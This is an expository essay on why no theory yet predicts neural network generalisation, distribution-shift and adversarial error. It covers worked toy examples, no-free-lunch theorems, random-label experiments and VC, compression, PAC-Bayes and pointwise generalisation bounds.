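# Why no general theory yet predicts how neural networks generalise, fail under distribution shift or resist adversarial perturbations

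## Three kinds of error and what it means to predict them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the function's general form, collect examples of inputs paired with correct outputs, and run an optimisation procedure that changes the weights until the function reproduces the examples. Networks made this way classify images, transcribe speech and produce text. They also mostly work on inputs that were not among the examples, which researchers call generalisation. The same networks can fail when the inputs come from a different camera or hospital than the examples did (distribution shift), or when someone alters an input by an amount too small for a person to notice (an adversarial example).

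Partial theories exist for all three kinds of error. Mathematicians have proved upper bounds on the error of some networks, experimenters have found regular laws relating error to network size and amount of data, and physicists have solved simplified networks exactly. No theory yet predicts all three error rates of a realistic network before anyone measures them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is on its way, but even they call present understanding "primitive" and note that engineers found most training methods by trial and error.

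### A function fitted to examples

Write the network as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ the list of all weights. The training data are $n$ pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ of input and correct label, which we treat as independent draws from some probability distribution $D$. A loss $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels on those pairs. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one small step many times:

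$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\gamma\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the step moves the weights in the opposite direction, by an amount that the learning rate $\gamma$ controls. The loss is a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, which is needed because most tiny changes to the weights leave that number the same, so it gives no direction to move in.

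Simon and colleagues point out that anyone with the code can record every weight and every gradient, and that the difficulty lies in the number of interacting parts. However, nobody can write down a formula for $D$ when it is the distribution of photographs or of English sentences.

Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit the training data exactly. Many weight settings therefore reproduce every training label, and the corresponding functions may disagree everywhere else. The network's architecture, starting weights and update rule determine which function training produces. A learning method's tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well is its inductive bias. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain that the theorems of 1980s learning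 theory need a sample that is large compared with the richness of the class of functions. Deep networks don't meet this condition because the class is far too rich and the sample far too small. Adding still more weights does surprisingly little harm. Once a network is large enough, its performance depends only weakly on the number of weights, and Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, count this among the more puzzling facts a theory has to reproduce.

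### Four formulas

The training error is the share of training examples that the fitted network $f$ gets wrong:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\neq y_i]$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For an overparameterised network the training error is often zero, which makes it useless as a guide to anything else. The in-distribution error is the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same distribution:

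$$\mathrm{err}_D(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)\neq y]$$

Engineers estimate the in-distribution error, $\mathrm{err}_D(f)$, by keeping some examples out of training and counting the mistakes on those. The generalisation gap is this error minus the training error, $\mathrm{err}_D(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)$, so it equals the in-distribution error when the training error is zero.

For the out-of-distribution error the function stays as it is and the distribution changes from $D$ to some other $D'$:

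$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D'}[f(x)\neq y]$$

Error under distribution shift has a separate value for every new distribution $D'$, so it is undefined until someone specifies $D'$. Aaronson and colleagues stress that the classical theorems give no guarantee under even the mildest shift, because they assume that training and test data share one distribution.

The robust error goes back to $D$ and adds an opponent, who may add to each input a perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$:

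$$\mathrm{err}^{\mathrm{rob}}_{\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1[f(x+\delta)\neq y]\Big]$$

An input counts as a failure if any point in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it produces a mistake. The ball includes the input itself, so the robust error is never below the in-distribution error. The usual convention is to measure a perturbation by its largest change to any single coordinate, which for an image means the largest change to any pixel value. Researchers have also studied rotations and smooth distortions.

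The first three formulas define average-case quantities, which can be estimated by testing enough random examples. The fourth contains a maximum, which makes it a worst-case quantity. Finding one successful perturbation proves that an input is vulnerable, but failing to find one in a thousand attempts proves very little, so experiments that search for perturbations can only give a lower bound on the robust error.

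"Worst case" has a second use in this field, which is easy to confuse with the one involving an opponent. A theorem that holds for every possible data distribution, including those that never occur in practice, is also called worst-case, even if it concerns ordinary average error. Simon and colleagues want theorists to give more weight to accurate predictions of typical behaviour than to such guarantees.

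### One task, two classifiers

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised an artificial task simple enough to work out all these errors by hand. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, $x_1$, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt d = 0.03$, the sign of any one weak feature matches the label about 51.2% of the time.

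One classifier uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time. Another uses only the weak features and predicts the sign of their average. Averaging 10,000 independent numbers leaves their mean at $0.03y$ and shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The average has the wrong sign only when it misses its mean by more than three standard deviations in the direction of zero. This happens 0.13% of the time, so the second classifier is right on 99.87% of new examples.

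Suppose next that the data change so that the weak features are no longer related to the label and each has mean zero. The averaging classifier then scores 50%. Now suppose instead that the data stay the same, but an adversary can shift each feature by 0.06. Shifting every weak feature against the label moves the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The averaging classifier is then right only in the 0.13% of cases where random variation moves the average more than three standard deviations toward the label. The strong feature has size 1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and the classifier that uses it still scores 95%.

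| Accuracy | New data from the same distribution | Weak correlations vanish | Each weak feature moved 0.06 against the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 50% | 0.13% |
| The strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The pushes lower accuracy so much because of their direction. If each feature were pushed by 0.06 up or down at random, independently of the others, the pushes would almost cancel in the average, and accuracy would fall only to 99.86%. A push of 0.06 is hard to notice because the features have a natural spread of 1.

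Combining all the features more cleverly does not prevent these failures. The best possible classifier for the original distribution gives the strong feature some weight and the weak features more, and is right about 99.95% of the time. Its accuracy drops to about 67% when the weak correlations vanish, and to below 1% against the opponent. Tsipras and colleagues emphasise that in their task unlimited data lead to this fragility, although one might have hoped such data would cure it.

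Ordinary practice does the same. An engineer who tests both classifiers on 1,000 held-out examples will count one or two mistakes for the averaging classifier and about fifty for the other, and will almost certainly choose the averaging classifier, which is the fragile one. The validation measured in-distribution error correctly, but that error contains no information about the other two columns of the table. Training can also favour a fragile classifier. For slightly stronger weak features ($\eta$ of at least $4/\sqrt d$, or 0.04 here), Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear method which minimises the ordinary loss produces a classifier with over 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs and under 1% against the opponent. If the method instead minimises the loss under the worst perturbation, it finds the strong feature. Researchers dispute whether real data force such a choice between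 accuracy and robustness.

### Explaining, bounding and predicting

Suppose the averaging classifier is deployed at a new site and its accuracy falls to 50%. An investigator correctly finds that it relies entirely on weak features, which no longer correlate with the label. If the accuracy had held up, she could have explained that equally well by saying that the correlations had persisted. Such an explanation can be true and useful without letting anyone predict the accuracy at the next site.

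Tsipras and colleagues also prove a bound, which is stronger than the numbers in the table because it covers every classifier for their task, however it was obtained. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-a$, its accuracy against an opponent who can move each feature by $2\eta$ is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,a$, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. For $p=0.95$ the factor $\frac{p}{1-p}$ is 19. The averaging classifier has $a=0.00135$, so its robust accuracy can be at most 2.6%. The true figure is 0.13%, so the bound is correct but about nineteen times too high. For a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy the bound is 95%, and the strong feature alone attains it exactly. For one with 94% the formula gives 114%, which is uninformative because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

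This bound limits how good a classifier can be. Most bounds in learning theory instead guarantee that the error is no higher than some maximum. They share the weakness, because the true error may be anywhere below that maximum, and a maximum no better than guessing is vacuous. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore require more of a bound than validity. They list seven requirements. The calculated error should rise and fall with the true error when the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture or the training algorithm changes. It should also be close to the true error, take little computation and rest on a proof.

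A prediction commits itself to a figure. Four tests separate a predictive theory from the other two kinds of account:

1. The theorist states the figure before anyone runs the evaluation.
2. The inputs to the calculation are quantities that someone can actually measure, on the network, on the training data or on whatever is available from the new setting.
3. The result is a number with a stated margin, so that "accuracy will suffer" does not count.
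4. The theory holds for networks and data other than those to which its author fitted it.

These tests do not require a proof, although Valle-Pérez and Louis want one, so an empirical law that nobody can derive would pass if it kept giving the right numbers. The tests also leave out some of what Simon and colleagues hope for in a mature theory, such as that it should be intuitive and start from first principles, but they keep the requirement that it make quantitative statements that experiments can check. The four tests apply to any of the three errors, whereas the seven requirements of Valle-Pérez and Louis concern only in-distribution error.

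The arithmetic behind the table passes the first three tests easily, because whoever invents a task knows its distribution. It does not extend to real data. Tsipras and colleagues tried linear classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only faintly correlated with the label, while the robustly trained one gave them none. A classifier restricted from the start to well-correlated pixels was robust without special training, and as they let in more pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell. This pattern fits their model, which is encouraging, but no one calculated the MNIST error rates from the model beforehand.

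### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, rule out a theory that predicts error from the network and the training procedure alone, with no assumption about the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, show why with a small example. The task is to predict from three yes-or-no attributes whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible bowls, and the training data cover six of them. The other two can be labeled in four ways. Whatever a learning method predicts for those two bowls, it is right about both under one labeling, right about one under two labelings, and wrong about both under the remaining one. If all four labelings are equally likely, every method has an expected error of one half on the unseen bowls.

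A second version gives a bound for a single task instead of an average. For any learning algorithm for two-way classification, and any training set smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some function solves perfectly but on which the algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof pairs tasks that differ only in the label of one unseen input. Both tasks in a pair have the same training data, so the algorithm gives the same answer for that input and is wrong in one of them. Averaged over all tasks, it is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs. At least half of all inputs are unseen, so the average error is at least 1/4, and some task must have at least that error. The figures 1/7 and 1/8 follow by elementary probability. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises this version for a computer proof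 assistant.

Researchers have disagreed from the start about how much this matters in practice. Treating all labelings as equally likely assumes that the examples seen so far carry no information about the rest, and critics have objected that this makes learning impossible by definition. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with the critics and argue that anyone who assumes a uniform distribution must justify it. Wolpert, who proved the original results, replies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that he uses that distribution as a tool and never meant to advocate it. He concludes from the mathematics that an algorithm generalises to the extent that it is "aligned" with the tasks the world presents. His favourite example is a scientist who picks the method with the *worst* score on held-out data. Over all conceivable tasks, she wins as often as a colleague who picks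 the method with the best score. Hardly anyone would copy her, but Wolpert's point is that our confidence in rejecting her approach depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

Both sides accept the weaker conclusion that a procedure that maps data to a classifier must have an inductive bias, and that it succeeds where that bias fits the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take the bias as an explicit input, a set of candidate functions, and that one can then prove these methods sensible relative to that choice. This helps less with deep networks, because their set of candidate functions is so large that most of the bias has to come from somewhere else.

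In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) suggest why the match is so often good. They measure the simplicity of data by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Almost all conceivable data are complex. At most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real datasets and their labels, however, compress a great deal, and networks also seem to be biased towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and found that the networks still generalised. They also found that language models are biased towards number sequences with short descriptions, even before any training.

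I think this is good evidence that a match exists, and it helps explain the everyday success of networks. It does not predict a given network's error, partly because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so in practice we have only upper bounds. Simon and colleagues list a theory of the structure in natural data among the field's open problems.

Shifted and adversarial inputs raise a further difficulty, which Goldblum and colleagues separate from the no-free-lunch theorems. A bias can suit the original task almost perfectly and still leave the network unable to handle other inputs, as happens with the averaging classifier. A general preference for few, strong features would not solve the problem. If the strong feature loses its connection with the label while the weak ones keep theirs, the result reverses, with the single-feature classifier dropping to 50% accuracy and the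 averaging classifier staying at 99.87%. The training data are the same whichever change occurs.

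## Proven bounds on the generalisation gap

If new data come from the same distribution as the training data, mathematicians can prove an upper bound on the generalisation gap that holds with high probability whatever that distribution is, though they cannot calculate the error itself. For modern networks, the classical bounds are far above 100%. Later work brought some bounds below the error rate of random guessing by taking into account the particular function that training produced.

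### From one function to a whole class

Take a single function $f$ that someone fixed before seeing the data. Each training example is then an independent trial that $f$ gets right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, limits how far the average can stray:

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{err}_D(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)>t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2}$$

With $n=50{,}000$ examples and $t=0.01$, the right-hand side is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. This is why held-out test sets work. On 10,000 test images that played no part in training, the measured error is, with 95% confidence, at most 1.2 percentage points below the true error.

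The inequality does not apply to the training error of a trained network, because training uses the same examples to choose a function that fits them. If a million people each guess twenty coin tosses, about one of them will get all twenty right, but that person still has only an even chance of guessing the next toss correctly.

Uniform convergence is the classical remedy. It requires the gap to be small for every function in the class at once, so that it is also small for whichever one training picks. For a class of $N$ functions, the chance that at least one has a gap above $t$ is at most $N$ times the chance for a single function. Setting this product equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $N$ functions together,

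$$\mathrm{err}_D(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

An image classifier with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent at most $2^{52.8\text{ million}}$ functions, so $\ln N$ is about 36.6 million. With 50,000 training images, the square root comes to 19, so the error exceeds the training error by at most 1,900 percentage points.

Counting stored numbers is crude because many weight settings compute the same function. A finer measure is the number of ways the class can label a given set of points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ is the largest number of points to which the class can give all $2^d$ possible two-way labelings. For straight lines in a plane, $d$ is three. A line can separate three points in all eight ways if they are not in a row, but no four points allow all sixteen. Once the number of points $n$ exceeds $d$,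 the number of labelings grows roughly like $n^d$ instead of $2^n$. Its logarithm is then small compared with $n$, so the bound on the generalisation gap falls as data accumulate.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues turned this into a sample size in 1989. Suppose a learner always finds a function in the class that fits every training example. Its in-distribution error is then at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as soon as

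$$n\ge\max\left(\frac4\epsilon\log_2\frac2\delta,\ \frac{8d}{\epsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\epsilon}\right)$$

For an error of 10% and a confidence of 95%, the larger term is about $562\,d$, so 50,000 images suffice only if the VC dimension is 89 or less. The VC dimension of a network with $P$ weights in $L$ layers grows at most like $PL\log P$. Li and Xu (2026) compare their own bound with this one in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, and they calculate $PL\log P$ as 67 million for a 20-layer image network with 269,000 weights. With a VC dimension that large, the sample-size theorem would require about 38 billion images, but they trained the network on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. A more careful calculation of the VC dimension would not help much, because the known lower bound is almost as large.

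### Networks that fit random labels

The fault in these numbers may be that they count every function a network can represent, when gradient descent might reach only a small, well-behaved subset. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one of the ten classes at random, then training standard networks without changing the optimiser settings. The images don't predict these labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

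| Network (no explicit regularisation) | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

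Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fitted all of them, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of guessing. The networks evidently learned whatever regularity remained and memorised the rest.

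The case against the classical bounds has four steps:

1. A bound based on capacity assigns a single number $B$ to a class of functions and a sample size, and the gap is at most $B$ for every data distribution.
2. The experiment changes only the labels. The network and the number of examples stay the same, so $B$ stays the same.
3. With random labels the training error is zero and the test error is 90%, so $B$ must be at least 0.9.
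4. For correctly labelled photographs the same bound therefore allows a gap of 90 percentage points, where the actual gap of the Inception network is 14.

This rules out more than VC dimension. Rademacher complexity, a later and usually sharper measure of capacity, is the average success with which a class fits random labels $\sigma_i=\pm1$ on the actual training inputs:

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big]$$

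The Rademacher complexity of a class that fits every random labelling is 1, the largest possible value for functions with outputs of $\pm1$, so the resulting bound gives no information. Uniform stability also fails, because it measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example is replaced, in the worst case over all datasets, and so doesn't take into account whether the labels make sense.

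The experiment also counts against explicit regularisation as the main explanation. Engineers often penalise large weights or switch off random units during training, both textbook methods of preventing overfitting. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels when both were used. Without any regularisation, it classified 59.8% of real test images correctly, compared with 77.8% with every form of regularisation used and 0.1% for guessing.

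The theorems remain true, since a ceiling of 1,900% is still correct. The argument does not apply to bounds that fall outside its opening premise because they assume something about the data or depend on the function that training found. The experiment also shows only that networks could memorise natural images, not that they do. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, attribute the problem to the missing assumption about the data. The classical bounds have to hold for pathological distributions as well as for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness and most pictures clearly show either a cat or a dog. They argue that no account can explain success on images without using such structure. This agrees with the no-free-lunch theorems, but listing helpful properties does not yet give a numerical bound.

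### Restricting the class to what training finds

An obvious repair is to apply uniform convergence only to functions with some property that trained networks share, such as small weights. The simplest version of this works poorly. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to the MNIST digits by choosing the exact solution with the smallest weights. Its norm, the overall size of the weights, was about 220, and its test error was 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. Preprocessing also changes the scale of the inputs, so the two norms are not strictly comparable, but the example shows that the norm alone does not predict test error. The results are much worse for deep networks. Li and Xu evaluated a well-known bound built from products of weight norms on networks trained on MNIST and obtained values above $10^{15}$.

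The class can be restricted further, to the functions that gradient descent produces from typical training sets. No smaller class would suffice, so if uniform convergence can work at all, it should work for this one. Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019 that it can fail even here. A simplified version of their argument uses only a linear classifier. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to $0.0224\,y$, and 100,000 coordinates of random noise, scaled so that the noise vector has length about 1. Gradient descent takes a single step from zero weights on 1,000 examples, which makes the weights proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

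The classifier is right when its score times the correct label is positive. Up to a constant factor, the signal contributes $1{,}000\times0.0224^2\approx0.5$ to this product for every input. On a new input the noise contributes about $\pm0.1$, because fresh noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in the training set. The classifier therefore errs on fewer than one new input in a million. The weights also contain a copy of each training input's noise, which adds 1 to the product for that input. The product is then about 1.5 on training inputs, so the training error is zero and the true generalisation gap is almost zero.

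Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input, while keeping the signal and the label, produces a dataset exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. The classifier's score on each reversed input is about $0.5-1=-0.5$, so it gets all of them wrong. Uniform convergence requires that on a typical sample *every* classifier in the class has a sample error close to its true error. But the reversed dataset is a typical sample, and the classifier's error on it is 100% while its true error is almost zero. The ceiling on the generalisation gap is therefore close to 100%, even when the class contains only classifiers that training produces.

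The argument applies to bounds that limit the generalisation gap in both directions, as the usual proofs do, and its example is artificial. It proves that uniform convergence can fail for a learner that generalises almost perfectly, but not that this happens in a particular image network. Li and Xu cite the result as one reason for abandoning bounds that cover a whole class.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked more broadly whether any bound could be close to the true error in every case. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025; a different Zhang) summarise their answer as showing that uniformly tight bounds are unattainable for overparameterised models. In the oatmeal example, the training data are not enough to tell how many of the two unseen bowls the classifier gets right, so a bound computed from those data and the classifier must allow for two mistakes. That bound is far too high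 when the classifier gets both right. Letting the bound also depend on the training algorithm does not solve the problem if the algorithm learns some tasks well, because data from such a task could also have come from one on which it fails. A bound can still be tight on natural data, but only if it relies on an assumption that is false for other data.

### Weighting functions by simplicity

Uniform convergence treats all $N$ functions alike, and the failure probability $\delta$ is shared equally among them. Nothing in the proof requires equal shares. One can choose weights $P(h)$ that add up to 1, before seeing the data, and allow each function $h$ a failure probability of $P(h)\,\delta$. The total is still $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the countable-hypothesis bound, which Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, puts at the centre of his case:

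$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}$$

With equal weights $P(h)=1/N$, this reduces to the earlier formula, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also notes. With unequal weights, the size of the class no longer matters. The class may even be infinite, as long as training ends on a function that had a large weight from the start. The weights, called a prior, need not be true in any sense, because the bound still holds when they are badly chosen, although it becomes loose.

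A natural choice of $P$ gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. If someone who knows the architecture can reconstruct $h$ from a file of $C$ bits, then $\ln\frac1{P(h)}$ is at most $C\ln2+2\ln C$. Wilson's method is to train the network in any way, compress it, and put the training error and compressed file size into the formula.

With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 10 percentage points only if the network can be compressed to a file of about 1,400 bits, or 177 bytes. If the compressed network makes no mistakes on the training data, a sharper version of the argument allows about 900 bytes. The small Inception network's 1.65 million weights take up 6.6 megabytes uncompressed.

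The same formula passes the random-label test. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes can reproduce them all from the images, so for almost every such labelling its file must contain at least $50{,}000\times\log_2 10\approx166{,}000$ bits. The square root is then at least 1.07, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. For true labels, a much shorter file may exist, and the bound can then be low.

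PAC-Bayes bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning and Bayesian statistics, save further bits. They concern a whole distribution $Q$ over functions that fit the data, from which one draws a function at random for each prediction. A standard form, valid for all $Q$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\mathrm{err}_D(h)]\le\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

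The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which is the average of $\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$ under $Q$, replaces $\ln\frac1{P(h)}$. Suppose the prior $P$ spreads each weight evenly between −1 and 1. If $Q$ spreads a weight evenly over a window of width 0.0002, that weight adds $\ln 10{,}000\approx9.2$ to the divergence. If the network works equally well anywhere in a window of width 0.2, $Q$ can use that wider window, and the weight adds only $\ln10\approx2.3$. The bound is therefore lower for networks that tolerate imprecise weights.

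Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first non-vacuous bound of this kind for a deep network with many more weights than training examples. They used Gaussians for both distributions and optimised $Q$ to make the right-hand side as small as they could. Wilson reports that the bound was informative for networks trained on MNIST and vacuous for those trained on MNIST with noisy labels, as it should be. However, the bound applies to the randomised network that draws its weights from $Q$, not to the ordinary network an engineer would deploy.

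Lotfi and colleagues (2022) combined PAC-Bayes with heavy compression, including rounding the trained parameters to a small set of values. They proved, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The networks that Li and Xu trained on the same images misclassified 5.8% to 7.7% of the test set. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that the bound is within a factor of two or three of the error that ordinary training achieves, whereas classical bounds were too high by factors of hundreds or more.

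Later versions cover language models with billions of weights. These bounds have to account for a loss with no upper limit and for the dependence between successive words in a text. Wilson describes them as non-vacuous too, and mentions work by Finzi and colleagues (2025) in which they follow the Chinchilla scaling law, an empirical formula for how a language model's loss falls with its size and its data. Language models are easier in one respect, because many of them have more words of training text than weights. The results limit the average loss per word rather than the share of mistakes, so they are not directly comparable with the 16.6%.

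### Whether a tight bound explains anything

Wilson concludes from these results that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", a reply to the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. He first points out that the supposedly strange behaviour is not specific to networks. A polynomial of degree 150 fits simple data with a simple curve, but can also fit pure noise perfectly, if its training loss includes a penalty $\sum_j\gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma>1$, which penalises higher powers more heavily. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method equivalent to a model with infinitely many features, fits the partly random CIFAR-10 labels with no training error and still generalises reasonably well.

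Wilson's general principle is a "soft inductive bias", meaning a flexible model that can represent almost anything, combined with a preference for simple solutions among those that fit. The ability to fit noise is then harmless. He adds that larger trained networks often compress into smaller files than small ones do, which would explain why extra weights help. He also argues that the optimiser matters less than people think, because researchers obtained networks that generalised competitively by drawing weights at random until they found a setting with low loss.

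Wilson's argument refutes the claim that deep networks contradict learning theory, but it is less useful for prediction. His method needs a trained and compressed network, so it cannot give a bound for one that has not been trained yet. He says himself that it is an open question why larger networks should prefer simpler functions. His claim also excludes networks' ability to learn their own features, which he regards as the main difference between them and other methods. His bounds cover only the original distribution, so the averaging classifier would receive an excellent bound because it is a very short program, even though it is fragile.

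Zhang and Louis object that even a tight bound may not explain why a network generalises. They plotted the two terms of the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues separately against training set size. The compressed network's training error was large, although ordinary networks reach almost zero, and it grew with the size of the training set until it was close to the compressed network's test error. The divergence term, which is supposed to measure complexity, hardly changed with the amount of data and was equally flat for MNIST and the much harder CIFAR-10. Most of the bound's value therefore came from the training error. They conclude that such a bound may reflect the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalises.

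The theorem accounts for the compressed network's small generalisation gap, but it does not explain why the uncompressed network generalises. Engineers want to know about the uncompressed network, which has near-zero training error and lower test error than the compressed one.

Zhang and Louis, who audited measures that change under harmless adjustments to training, favour a different PAC-Bayes bound, developed by Valle-Pérez and Louis. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set, and falls as that probability rises. On two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the bound was close to the measured errors, ranked the three datasets correctly and fell with more data at about the right rates. This is much closer to a prediction than anything from VC theory. However, calculating the probability requires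 replacing the network with a Gaussian process. The result is the same for every optimiser and leaves out feature learning, so the bound cannot distinguish between two ways of training the same architecture.

### A bound for the individual trained network

Li and Xu try to keep feature learning in the calculation. Their starting point is a modification of the countable-hypothesis bound. Instead of the prior weight of the single function $f$, they use the weight that a prior $\pi$ gives to all functions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, a set they write as $B(f,\varepsilon)$. Up to constants and a small term for the confidence level,

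$$\mathrm{gap}(f)\lesssim\inf_{\varepsilon}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}}{n}}\right\}$$

A larger $\varepsilon$ means a coarser description of the function, which increases the first term and decreases the second. The $\varepsilon$ that best balances the two terms can differ from one trained network to the next, which is why the bound is called pointwise.

For a fully connected network they then work out what the second term depends on. Let $F_{l-1}$ be the table of all activations that the training inputs produce in layer $l-1$, and $d_l$ the width of layer $l$. In simplified form their result is

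$$\mathrm{gap}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{L}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,d_{\mathrm{eff}}\big(F_{l-1}F_{l-1}^{\top}\big)}$$

The effective dimension $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary by more than the chosen resolution. If the activations of a 4,096-unit layer vary by more than that in only twelve directions, the layer's effective dimension is about twelve. The sum under the root is the network's Riemannian dimension. It depends on what the network has learned, unlike the number of weights.

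The formula requires the loss to be bounded and the training and test data to come from the same distribution. Under these conditions alone, Li and Xu prove only a version of the bound that includes the activations on the whole unknown distribution, which nobody can observe. The version that uses only the training data also requires new inputs to produce activations that lie almost entirely in the directions already visible in the training set. They acknowledge that whether trained networks meet this requirement is an open problem. In their experiments, they also replaced the sensitivity of the output to changes in a middle layer with a product of weight norms, which gives a certified bound only under conditions they did not check.

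They tested fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST, varying the width of seven of those layers, and residual networks (ResNets) of 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10. For the calculation, they treated the ResNets as fully connected. The table shows the smallest and largest network of each kind.

| Network | Weights | Measured gap | VC estimate | Riemannian dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
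| Width 64, MNIST | 6.0 million | 2.05% | $9.3\times10^{8}$ | $6.4\times10^{7}$ |
| Width 4,096, MNIST | 115 million | 2.10% | $2.1\times10^{10}$ | $4.8\times10^{7}$ |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 7.52% | $6.7\times10^{7}$ | $8.8\times10^{6}$ |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 5.76% | $2.7\times10^{9}$ | $2.6\times10^{6}$ |

The Riemannian dimension falls as the networks grow, while the VC estimate rises steeply. For the residual networks, the generalisation gap also shrinks, but only by a factor of 1.3, compared with 3.4 for the dimension. On MNIST, the dimension falls steadily with width, but the gap fluctuates between 1.6% and 2.15% with no trend.

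These dimensions must still be converted into error bounds. Dividing the smallest by the 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 7, or 700%, before adding the other terms and constants. A bound of 10 percentage points would require a dimension of around 500, about five thousand times smaller. The bound is a large improvement on VC theory but is still vacuous for every network in the experiment.

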